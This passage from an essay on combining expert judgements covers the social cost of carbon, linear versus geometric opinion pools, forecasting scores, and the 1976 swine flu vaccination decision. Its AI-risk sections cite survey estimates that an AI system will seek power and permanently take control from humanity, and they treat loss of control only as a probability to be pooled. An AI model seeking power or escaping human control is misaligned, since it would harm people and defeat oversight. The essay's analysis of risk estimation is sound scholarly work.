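When *η* is 1, this is the same as averaging the discount factors. If *η* is 2, and half the population discounts at Stern's 0.1% and half at Nordhaus's 1.5%, the group's rate starts at 0.8%. It falls to 0.56% after a century and 0.38% after two, and eventually approaches 0.1%.

The rate falls because the two halves of the population trade with each other. The impatient half consumes more than its share early on and the patient half consumes more later, so after 200 years the impatient half receives only about a fifth of all consumption. Its preferences then count for less because it did more of its consuming earlier. When Heal and Millner ran DICE with this compromise rate, the social cost of carbon was between the Stern and Nordhaus values for every *η* they tried.

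As a model of politics, this has weak points. It assumes that people, or heirs who share their values, live for centuries and can make the trades. A falling rate can also lead a society to abandon its own plans. If people a century from now started again with equal weights, they would return to 0.8% and might cancel investments that had looked worthwhile at 0.56%. A more basic problem is that no measurement can show which *ρ* is correct. Evidence could in principle show that FUND or PAGE was wrong about the damage from warming, so averaging over models gives a provisional answer to a factual question. Averaging over values of *ρ* is instead a way of sharing influence between people who may never agree.

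### Revision and repeal

The working group had promised regular updates. When it reran the calculation with newer versions of the same models, the central value for emissions in 2050 rose from $45 to $71, according to a later document from the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon. In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its figures. The EPA kept using similar models but counted only domestic damage and discounted it at 3% and 7%. By 2019 this had lowered the estimates to between $1 and $8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). President Biden restored the earlier figures in 2021, adjusted for inflation, which made the central value $51. Two groups of states sued. A judge in Louisiana blocked the figures for a month, but the appeals courts dismissed both cases because the states could not show that the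 estimates themselves had harmed them.

The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced the old method and put the cost of a ton emitted in 2020 at $190. A peer reviewer called the report a "huge advance". The estimate rose partly because of better science and partly because of lower discount rates, and the figures for 2030 roughly separate the two effects. At the same 2.5% discount rate, the estimate rose from $89 to $140. Lowering the rate to the EPA's new central rate of 2% raised it to $230, according to the table in the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

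Trump disbanded the working group again on his first day back in office in January 2025. That May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued a memorandum, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025). It told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on emissions except where the law plainly required it, which Clark expected to be in "few to none" of their decisions. Friedman reported Greenstone as saying that "feelings, not facts" would now guide federal policy. Clark argued that the uncertainties were too great, citing economic growth, adaptation, discount rates and even whether human emissions were changing the climate. The 2010 group had acknowledged many of the same uncertainties and responded with a range. Leaving the damage out of the calculation has much the same effect as setting it at zero, which is below every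 model's average in the 2010 exercise except FUND's at a 5% discount rate.

In February 2026 the EPA went further and rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which was a legal basis for regulating them. It also repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from 2012 onwards (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*), including the car standards that the $21 figure had helped to justify. Health groups and a coalition of states have challenged the decision, and the states' case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). The social cost of carbon is still used outside the federal government. *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope 2026) reported in October that Virginia's governor had included it in a new energy plan. Researchers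 also continue to revise it. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist 2026) describes a new estimate for lost work in hot weather alone.

The pooled figure worked well as a compromise between experts, and nobody had to concede that a rival's model was right. It replaced various incompatible values, and agencies used it in at least seven major rules within about a year. A federal appeals court upheld its use in 2016, and the Department of Energy still defended the group's method in January 2020, almost three years after Trump had withdrawn it.

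The group pooled three models, but the result was not a compromise between political opponents. Officials of a single administration decided whether to count foreign damage and how heavily to discount the future. Their opponents rejected those choices, and the next administration could lower the number drastically by changing them, without disputing the weights on DICE, PAGE and FUND. Some supporters of climate action also found the number of little use. Kaufman (2026) observes in *What economists just don't get about climate change* that economists tend to ask how to cut the next ton most cheaply, while most advocates want to change the whole energy system.

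A president could withdraw the social cost of carbon with a signature, because it was an input to other rules and no statute set its value. Howard and Livermore (2019), in *Sociopolitical Feedbacks and Climate Change*, argue that climate policies last longer if they lead companies to make large investments they cannot recover, or if many people come to rely on them, as they might on a carbon tax whose revenue the government returns. A tax tied to measured temperatures would also have left officials less control over revisions.

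## Averaging odds instead of probabilities in estimates of AI risk

The carbon working group took the ordinary mean of its models. In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that ordinary means had made estimates of AI risk far too high. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each of six steps was, leading from the invention of human-level AI to a catastrophe in which an AI system permanently takes power from humanity. Joseph Carlsmith had set out a similar chain in 2021, running from strong incentives to build such systems to a failure to contain one that has begun to seek power. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%, and direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

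To reach it, Bates drew one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the resulting risks were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Low results are common because one low answer makes the whole product small, however high the others are. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, even before the sixth answer is included. Bates then summarised the 5,000 risks by the geometric mean of their odds. Given the costs in the two-party example, a risk of 18.7% would more than justify the safeguards, but 1.6% would be too low.

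Most of the drop comes from that last step. Readers of the essay put the ordinary mean of the simulated risks at about 9.7%, six times the headline figure. In theory the simulation should not have lowered the mean, because the mean of a product of independent numbers equals the product of their means, so the remaining gap between 9.7% and 18.7% must come from a difference in the data or the calculation.

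Critics objected that relying on the geometric mean of odds can lead to bad bets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a gamble has a 1% or a 49% chance of success, and the gamble pays $80 if it succeeds and costs $20 if it fails. Someone who plays many times will win about a quarter of the games and gain an average of $5 a game. The geometric mean of the two odds corresponds to a probability of only 9%, which implies an average loss of $11 a game. The ordinary mean of the probabilities is therefore the better guide to action when the numbers describe one person's uncertainty about which risk they face.

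Bates treats both means as crude summaries and cares more about the spread, which suggests it is worth finding out whether the real risk is high or low. Bates also admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" if answers to different steps are correlated. People who are pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others, and mixing their answers with other people's would then understate the average risk.

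A and B's problem is different because no coin toss determined which of them is right, and both may be partly right. For combining two people's opinions, there are better arguments for averaging the odds than for averaging the probabilities.

### The geometric pool

Suppose that *n* parties put the odds of an event at *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ, and that their views receive weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ that sum to one. The geometric pool multiplies the odds together, each raised to the power of its weight:

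pooled odds = *o*₁^*w*₁ × *o*₂^*w*₂ × … × *o*ₙ^*w*ₙ.

With two parties and equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of the product of the parties' odds. If an event has more than two possible outcomes, the parties combine their probabilities for each outcome in the same way, then divide each result by the total so that the results sum to one.

A's odds are 1 to 4 and B's are 1 to 499. Their geometric mean is √(1/4 × 1/499) ≈ 0.0224, or odds of about 1 to 45, which corresponds to a probability of 2.2%. This is below the 4% threshold, so the parties reject the safeguards that they would have adopted under the linear pool, even though their beliefs and the costs are the same.

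| | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled probability | 10.1% | 2.2% |
| Net value of the safeguards | +30.5 | −9.1 |
| Weight A needs for the safeguards to pass | 19% | 63% |
| Pool if B's credence falls to one in a million | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| Pool of one A and four Bs | 4.16% | 0.5% |

For a yes-or-no event, the geometric pool always lies between the lowest and highest estimates, so some linear pool would give the same answer. Here, that linear pool would give A a weight of 10% and B a weight of 90%. A could reasonably ask why a method meant to treat the two equally should have that effect. B could reply that the two estimates differ by a factor of 125 in odds and that 2.2% is halfway between them in log odds.

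The geometric pool also gives both parties a reason to exaggerate. A could get the safeguards by claiming a credence of 47%, and B could block them again by claiming 0.1%. In a linear pool, only A can move the result much.

### Updating before or after pooling

Suppose A and B both learn of a test result that they agree is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Each multiplies their odds of catastrophe by ten, so A's credence rises from 20% to 71.4% and B's from 0.2% to 2.0%. They can then pool these new credences or update the pooled credence they had already agreed on.

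| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric pool | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Linear pool | 52.9% | 36.7% |

The geometric pool gives the same answer whether the parties update on shared evidence before or after pooling, because multiplying every party's odds by ten multiplies their geometric mean by ten. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, meaning that the group, seen from outside, updates as a single consistent person would.

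With a linear pool, the timing of a negotiation can determine the policy. Suppose the new evidence is reassuring, and 2.75 times as likely if the world is safe than if it isn't. If A and B pool their credences before the evidence arrives, it lowers their joint estimate to 3.9% and they drop the safeguards. If they wait for the evidence and then pool, they get 4.2% and adopt the safeguards. A party that expected the evidence could gain by speeding up or delaying the talks.

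In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this counts against the linear pool. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang. Daniel thinks a horse very probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very probably lost. A newspaper then reports that it won. Daniel's judgement has just proved better than Fang's, so his opinion about today's race should now count for more, but a pool with fixed weights doesn't allow for that change.

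The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had shown in 1968 how the weights would have to change. After the parties observe some evidence *E*, A's new weight should be

*w*(A) × *P*(A expects *E*) / [*w*(A) × *P*(A expects *E*) + *w*(B) × *P*(B expects *E*)],

where *P*(A expects *E*) is the probability A gave to the evidence before it arrived. Say that the alarming test result had a 50% chance of appearing in a world heading for catastrophe and a 5% chance in a safe one. A, who thought catastrophe fairly likely, would have given the result a probability of 14%, and B about 5%. A's weight then rises from 50% to 73%. The linear pool of the updated credences becomes 52.9%, exactly as if the parties had pooled first.

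So a linear pool can be consistent if the parties update their weights after every piece of evidence. This is sensible for a panel of forecasters. In a treaty, B would lose influence with each alarming result, even those it had considered possible all along, and would have to accept that rule in advance. A geometric pool avoids this bargaining by keeping the weights fixed, but then the weights can't reflect new evidence about who judges well.

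### Dietrich's theorem

A joint policy depends on values as well as beliefs, and parties may want to average both. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, asked which ways of doing so would make the group behave like one rational agent. The theorem starts from four conditions:

- The group has its own values and its own probabilities, and ranks options by their expected value.
- When everyone learns the same fact, the group's new preferences are the ones its old preferences implied for that case.
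- If all members hold identical beliefs about everything relevant, and all are indifferent between two options, then the group is indifferent too.
- Small changes in the members' preferences do not make the group's preferences jump.

Only one family of rules meets all four conditions. Under these rules, the group takes a linear average of its members' values and a geometric average of their beliefs.

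The third condition is much weaker than the usual requirement that a group respect any unanimous preference. Dietrich weakened it because people can agree on an action for contradictory reasons, which makes their unanimity spurious. An earlier result by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler kept more of the unanimity condition and set no condition on how the group learns. It led to linear averages of both values and beliefs.

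A duel shows the difference. Two gentlemen must decide whether to fight, and each thinks he would probably win. The second may have a better weapon, but the first thinks this is much less likely than the second does. Both value not fighting at zero.

| | Value if the first wins | Value if the second wins | Expected value of a duel | The same, once they learn there is no superior weapon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
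| First gentleman | 1 | −5 | +0.10 | +0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0 | 1 | +0.85 | +0.50 |
| Group with linear beliefs | 0.5 | −2 | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group with geometric beliefs | 0.5 | −2 | −0.74 | +0.01 |

Before the news, both groups refuse to fight, although both gentlemen want to. By the linear group's original probabilities, a duel without the weapon would be worth +0.08, so the group should plan to fight if it learns that there is no such weapon. But when it learns this and averages the gentlemen's updated beliefs, the value is −0.19 and it backs out. The geometric group follows the plan it made before the news.

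The theorem applies to A and B once they expect evidence, because they then have at least four possible states to consider (catastrophe or safety, each with or without the alarming result). It would not apply if there were only two states, catastrophe and safety, because linear averaging of beliefs would then also meet the conditions.

How much consistency matters depends on what the parties are setting up. An agency that will regulate AI for decades needs to make plans and keep them, and Dietrich warns that if a group updates inconsistently, people may manipulate it by withholding information. Two governments that vote once on a single package have less reason to care whether they jointly act like one rational person. B may prefer a deal that both sides can defend over consistent joint beliefs that neither side holds.

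### Near-zero estimates and the splitting of risks

The geometric pool is very sensitive to estimates close to zero. If B's credence were one in a million, the pool would be 0.05%, and the safeguards would be worth their cost only if a catastrophe meant a loss of about 80,000 units instead of 1,000. If B claimed that catastrophe was impossible, the pool would be zero whatever A believed, and no loss would be large enough to justify the safeguards. To avoid this problem in the survey, Bates changed every answer of 0% to 1% and every answer of 100% to 99%, which meant that an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than an answer of 100%.

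Using the geometric pool to calculate expected value can lead to absurd decisions. Suppose a fund can take a sure gain of 10 or a gamble that might pay 500. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, so the fund should take it. With the geometric pool of 1.04%, the gamble is worth only about 5, and the fund should choose the sure gain. If the second expert lowers the estimate to one in a billion and the prize is multiplied by a thousand, the gamble is still worth only about 5 under the geometric pool, even though one of two trusted experts gives it a 10% chance of paying 500,000.

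Defenders of the geometric pool answer that a competent forecaster almost never says one in a billion without overwhelming evidence. If the forecaster is competent, the estimate deserves its influence, and if not, the group should leave it out or raise it to some minimum. They add that the linear pool has the opposite fault of following the highest estimate. Both replies are fair, but the group must then decide who is competent and where to set the minimum. In a dispute over AI, the parties would disagree most about those questions. A minimum of one in a thousand, for example, would replace B's estimate of one in a million and raise the pool from 0.05% to 1.6%.

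Sometimes neither pool is right, because the decision depends on some other quantity. Suppose one expert thinks a treaty has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. The first expects it to last 10 years and the second 1,000, an average of 505. The linear pool of the annual risks implies it will last about 20 years, and the geometric pool about 96. People who want to know how long the treaty will last would do better to average the lifetimes.

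A less familiar weakness is that the result can depend on how the parties divide up the possible outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of two forecasters who agree that there is a 50% chance of rain but disagree on whether it would be heavy or light. Geometric pooling gives a 50% chance of rain when rain is a single outcome, and 48% when heavy and light rain are separate outcomes.

The effect can be much larger with AI risk. Suppose two parties both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. One attributes 4.5 percentage points of this to loss of control over AI and 0.5 to human misuse, and the other does the reverse. Each expects the safeguards to prevent a loss of 25 at a cost of 20, so both support them. Pooling the three outcomes geometrically gives a probability of 1.5% for each kind of catastrophe and 3.1% in total, which is below the threshold. The group therefore rejects the safeguards,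 although both members support them and agree on their total benefit. Dietrich's third condition does not prevent this, because it protects agreement only where the parties share all their beliefs.

The linear pool would stay at 5% however finely the parties divided the risk. Elkin and Pettigrew also prove, for a standard family of accuracy measures, that if a group's probabilities are not a linear pool of its members' probabilities, there is always an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. In the example, both parties would expect 5% to be more accurate than 3.1%.

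### Pooling the evidence behind the opinions

A and B might average their credences because each suspects the other knows something they don't. Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart argued in 2023 that the geometric pool suits this purpose. If two people start with the same probabilities, observe different things and then pool their new probabilities geometrically, the result can exactly match what they would have believed if they had shared all their observations. The linear pool lacks this property.

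Pettigrew and Weisberg reply in *Geometric Pooling* that other methods share the property, including one based on harmonic means. The property also holds only if the parties disclose their probabilities for every detailed way the observations might turn out. A party that can list all of these possibilities could more easily say what it observed.

People usually report something simpler, such as their credence in a general hypothesis. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that geometric pooling then treats two people's evidence as if there were only half as much of it. They imagine two people observing a possibly biased coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in another 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, but their geometric pool is what one person would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100, so it favors the same hypotheses about the coin's bias as the full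 evidence does, but with too little confidence.

Averaging odds can greatly understate a rare risk when analysts hold independent evidence. Suppose two analysts both start by putting the risk from AI at 1%, and each independently finds evidence ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. Each now puts the risk at 9.2%, so the geometric pool of their odds also gives 9.2%, as does a linear pool of their probabilities. If they had exchanged their findings, both would put the risk at about 50%.

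One remedy is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which forecasters call extremising. If the coin observers initially thought the possible biases equally likely, using exponents of one instead of one half would make the pooled odds reflect all their evidence. But if they pooled again after more tosses, they would count the first tosses twice.

Evidence that only one side has is probably a small part of the dispute over AI. The two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had discussed the same arguments at length, so their remaining disagreement was mostly about how to interpret them. Averaging their odds or their probabilities cannot add information that neither camp has.

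### Scored forecasts

If we can't choose between the pools on theoretical grounds, we might be able to choose by past accuracy. One analysis compared different ways of combining forecasts on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast public events. Each question typically had several dozen forecasters. The table shows Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), and logarithmic scores, which penalize confident mistakes more heavily. Lower is better on both, and always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

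| Method | Brier score, all forecasts equal | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Logarithmic score, recent forecasts weighted more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.370 |

The geometric pool beat the linear pool on every measure, but its advantage was modest. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped about twice as much as changing the pool. Ville Satopää and colleagues reached a similar result in 2014 with 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric pool beat the linear pool and the median, and an extremised version did better still. In a 1978 experiment, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two pools performed about equally well. Seaver's participants mostly gave probabilities between 5% and 95%,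 a range in which the pools seldom differ much.

The geometric pool may have done well partly because the forecasters were too cautious, since it usually gives more extreme answers than the linear pool. Metaculus users were markedly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards. With both pools extremised by whatever amount worked best in hindsight, their Brier scores were the same and the geometric pool kept only a small lead on the logarithmic score. Nobody knows whether people who estimate AI risk are too cautious, so we can't tell whether the same correction would improve their pooled estimates.

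### COVID-19 projections and quantile averaging

Epidemiologists have tested a third method, quantile averaging, on forecasts of quantities. Suppose one model gives a 95% range of 800 to 1,200 deaths in a given week, and another gives 2,800 to 3,200. Quantile averaging takes the mean of the two lower limits, the mean of the two upper limits, and the mean at every other percentile, which produces a 95% range of 1,800 to 2,200 deaths. Both models assign that range a very low probability. The linear pool puts half the probability around 1,000 and half around 3,000, and its 95% range runs from just above 800 to just below 3,200.

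Emily Howerton and colleagues compared quantile averaging with the linear pool in 2023 and argued that the choice should depend on why the models disagree. Averaging the quantiles cancels some of the noise if the models all give noisy estimates of the same thing. But if the models are based on different theories of how an epidemic works, their disagreement is information about what might happen, and the linear pool preserves it.

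Howerton and colleagues also evaluated the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which since December 2020 had asked several teams to project the epidemic months ahead under common assumptions. The assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants made them inaccurate. While the assumptions held, the linear pool was consistently more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained the real outcomes about as often as they should.

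These projections informed vaccine policy through the experts who advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2021 the hub's teams modelled the coming winter with and without vaccinating children aged 5 to 11, and the difference gave the advisers an estimate of how much illness the vaccine would prevent. The advisers also considered the hub's work when discussing updated boosters in 2022. Because every team modelled both options, the advisers could compare them within each model before anyone averaged the results.

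A expects a loss of 1,000 in the worst 20% of cases, and B expects it in the worst 0.2%. Quantile averaging, which averages their losses case by case from the worst downwards, gives a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000 and a 19.8% chance of losing 500. The expected loss is 101, the same as with the linear pool, so safeguards that halved it would again be worth adopting. But the most likely disaster is a loss of 500, which neither A nor B thinks can happen. Disagreement about AI risk looks more like a clash of rival views than noise around a shared answer, and on Howerton's reasoning that favours the linear pool.

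### From frequent events to a single one

The evidence from scored forecasts is therefore mixed. The geometric pool did better on yes-or-no questions, while the linear pool has a good record on epidemic projections. It is also doubtful how far either result applies to AI catastrophe. The Metaculus analysis covered only probabilities between 1% and 99%, so it included no forecast as low as B's 0.2%, and the two pools differ most when one estimate is that close to zero.

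Scores on ordinary forecasting questions are useful because similar questions keep coming up, and a method that worked on the last hundred will probably work on the next. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI doesn't belong to any series of similar events. Forecasters have looked for precedents in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. According to the essay, most of the uncertainty is about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and these precedents provide no evidence about either.

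The Brier score for a given error in probability is the same whether the event is an election or the end of civilisation, so the scores also don't show how much an error matters to a policymaker. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 10.1% would have a Brier score of 0.010 and a forecast of 2.2% would have a score of 0.0005. The difference between these scores is about as small as those in the Metaculus table, but the difference between the two forecasts determines whether A and B adopt the safeguards.

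The parties would learn little about which pool is better by waiting. The geometric pool gives a 97.8% probability that the period covered by their estimates will end without a catastrophe, and the linear pool gives 89.9%, so that outcome would favour the geometric pool by a factor of only 1.09. A catastrophe would favour the linear pool by a factor of 4.6, but too late for anyone to use the result. In the meantime, A can cite the hub's record and B can cite Metaculus, each to support the average that gives the policy they already wanted.

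## The 1976 swine flu vaccination, a unanimous decision without shared beliefs

A and B know they disagree, because their estimates of the risk lead them to opposite policies, but people whose estimates lead them to the same policy may never notice that they disagree. In March 1976 a group of scientists and health officials unanimously advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate all Americans against a new influenza virus, though nobody had told Ford how likely an epidemic was. Two years later, at the health secretary's request, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg wrote an official study of the decision.

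### From Fort Dix to the White House

As Neustadt and Fineberg recount in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), influenza broke out among Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in January 1976. One recruit refused hospital treatment, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and several others had swine flu. Thirteen recruits had fallen ill with it, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught it. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and that people under 50 had no immunity to it. By March, nobody had found swine flu spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

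CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Its members agreed that a pandemic was possible, that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that CDC should plan how to administer it. David Sencer, CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum recommending that the government vaccinate 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million. He warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called for a decision within two weeks, because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grow the vaccine.

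Ford wanted to hear from outside experts first. On 24 March he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the developers of the two polio vaccines, and asked for a show of hands. Everyone raised a hand. Ford asked for objections and got a long silence, then offered to hear doubts privately in the Oval Office. He announced the programme that afternoon. One of the experts later regretted not saying that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. Agreement was also more likely because nobody had invited Russell Alexander, the member of the CDC committee who had pressed hardest for a pause.

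Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, and officials halted the programme on 16 December. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2010) write that there appeared to be more cases than chance would explain. They add that the benefits of the vaccine would have far outweighed this small risk if swine flu had been spreading.

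### The probabilities nobody stated

Most members of the CDC committee seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, each was prepared to bet "with nobody but himself." The range comes from interviews held after no pandemic had appeared, so hindsight may have lowered it. At the meeting nobody argued about numbers. Many of the doctors thought it unprofessional to put a figure on a judgement they couldn't support with laboratory evidence, especially in front of laymen.

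Without a number, the estimate could grow as it passed from one official to the next. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, and an aide replied that it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean that it was greater than zero, which he considered enough reason to act. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976." The advisers had not believed this. Someone who saw a 2% chance of a pandemic, and a 2% chance that it would be as deadly as the one in 1918, would put the chance of a repeat at one in 2,500.

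Some of the advisers didn't think they needed to estimate the probability of a pandemic. Reuel Stallones, a committee member, laid out four scenarios, with or without a pandemic and with or without a vaccination programme. In his view, public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. That assumes vaccination has no downside, which sets the decision threshold at zero, so that any possibility of a pandemic justifies the programme. The Guillain-Barré cases showed that the threshold was above zero.

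Some of the scientists involved in the decision did give numbers anonymously, for an academic study. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately so that they don't just follow the most senior person. The 15 participants answered in April and May. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (Dowdle, 2006) reports that they put the probability of further swine flu outbreaks at 10%. They expected any epidemic to be more like the milder ones of 1957 and 1968 than the one of 1918.

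Schoenbaum and colleagues then compared costs and benefits. They assumed a 10% chance of an epidemic and a cost of 50 cents per person to buy the vaccine and 50 cents to administer it. On those figures, offering the vaccine to everyone did not bring the largest net benefit. Offering it only to adults aged 25 and over was worth the cost if more than 59% of them accepted. The study appeared on 30 September, the day before vaccination began. The programme vaccinated about a fifth of the whole population.

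### Agreement for contradictory reasons

In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the official study, Neustadt and Fineberg explain how such a group could be unanimous. One expert might expect a mild pandemic, while another might think a pandemic unlikely but fear that it would be severe. Both can support vaccination without discussing how far the virus would spread or how deadly it would be, and only the person who must decide has a reason to start that discussion.

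Some invented numbers illustrate how people with different beliefs might vote the same way. Suppose vaccination is worth 10 units if a mild pandemic follows and 200 if a severe one does, and wastes 2 if there is no pandemic.

| | Mild pandemic | Severe pandemic | No pandemic | Expected value of vaccination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 30% | 0.1% | 69.9% | +1.80 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1% | 3% | 96.9% | +4.07 |
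| Linear pool | 15.05% | 1.55% | 83.4% | +2.94 |
| Geometric pool | 2.0% | 0.65% | 97.3% | −0.45 |

Both experts vote for vaccination, even though expert 1 thinks a mild pandemic is 300 times as likely as expert 2 does, and expert 2 thinks a severe one is 30 times as likely as expert 1 does. Vaccination also has the higher expected value under the linear pool, because that pool averages the experts' expected values. It has the lower expected value under the geometric pool, because the near-zero estimates reduce the pooled chance of any pandemic to 2.7%, which is lower than either expert's own figure.

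The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). He defined it as members of a group preferring the same option for reasons that conflict on facts, values or both. In his example, a poor country considers building a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens expect it to bring in so many goods and people that their old way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The others cherish the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group will be disappointed.

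Voting rules can attract the same kind of support. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a hypothetical dispute over an amendment in which supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters are on their side. Both sides therefore welcome a two-thirds majority rule.

Spurious unanimity makes it hard to design any general procedure for group decisions. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered procedures that meet these conditions:

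- The group forms its probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its values only from its members' values.
- If all members give the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group chooses the option with the highest expected value, and never chooses one if every member prefers some other.

They proved that any such procedure must take its probabilities from a single member and ignore everyone else's. This is why the official who averaged both the probabilities and the valuations of A and B adopted safeguards that both of them opposed. No averaging formula avoids this mistake in every case, though a better one might have avoided it in that case. Relaxing the requirement that the group maximise expected value does not help much either. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for a wider class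 of preferences.

The usual solution is to weaken the last condition, so that the group may sometimes overrule its members even when they all agree. Dietrich's theorem does this, as does an earlier result by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which requires the group to respect unanimity only when the members agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. Under either result, an official would not have to follow the two flu experts.

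### Whether a group may overrule its members

Mongin's argument for allowing it is that a preference is not in itself a reason. Someone who decides on behalf of others should act on their reasons, and here the reasons contradict each other. Expert 1 would tell the official that a severe pandemic is hardly worth considering, and expert 2 would say the same of a mild one. If each talked the other out of their fear, both would put each kind of pandemic at 0.1%, and vaccination would have an expected value of −1.79. If each instead came to share the other's fear, the value would be +7.66. An official who knows only that both experts favor vaccination can't tell which way a discussion between them would have gone. Mongin concludes that spurious unanimity gives no decisive reason either to act or to refuse.

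Unanimous experts can even be wrong in a way that an outsider can detect. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, see only their own, and put it back. An observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Both answer "odd". Someone who had drawn a black ball would have thought zero white balls most likely and answered "even", so the observer can infer that both drew white. The total is therefore two, and the observer should reject their unanimous answer. The two people are wrong because they have not told each other what they drew. The flu advisers had all seen the same data, so they had less private evidence to reveal, but they had not compared their odds.

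An official might also take wide disagreement about the probabilities as a sign that none of the experts knows much. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision-maker who for this reason chooses a safe option, although every expert prefers a risky one. The paper adds that overriding the experts in this way is harder to justify when the decision-maker has good reason to trust them.

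The flu experts, unlike the citizens who want a bridge, agree about what a good outcome would be. If expert 1's probabilities are right, vaccination is worth 1.80 by everyone's standards, and if expert 2's are right, it is worth 4.07. An official who refuses to vaccinate has to believe that both are wrong. With the bridge, some citizens will get an outcome they dislike even if the others have predicted its effects perfectly. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) builds on this distinction and proposes that a group should respect unanimity when its members share tastes, even if their beliefs differ. By that standard the official should vaccinate, and neither expert could defend a refusal.

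For people with common aims, this seems the stronger argument, but the official should not expect the agreement to last. If reliable evidence showed that the virus could cause only mild illness, expert 1 would still value vaccination at +1.60, but expert 2 would put it at −1.99 and want to stop. Something like this happened in April 1976, when Dowdle recalls that the experts heard rumours that British volunteers infected with the virus had developed only mild to moderate symptoms. A coalition for AI safeguards could break up in the same way if some members feared losing control of AI and others feared that terrorists would use it. If convincing proof emerged that people could control the systems, only the second group would still favour the safeguards.

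### Making the vaccine without using it

Sencer's two-week deadline came from the egg supply, so it applied only to making the vaccine, not to injecting it. The government could have ordered the vaccine at once, stored it, and begun vaccinating only if swine flu appeared again. Alexander raised this possibility on 10 March. He thought doctors should be cautious about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies, and he wanted the committee to say what evidence would justify going ahead. A *New York Times* reporter who attended told Neustadt and Fineberg that Alexander meant the question seriously and got no answer.

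Officials had several reasons for rejecting a stockpile:

- Vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity, whereas influenza makes people ill within days. CDC staff feared that the virus could sweep through a city in that time and that air travellers would carry it across the country.
- Clinics, doctors and volunteers would need time to organise, and the public would need time to respond.
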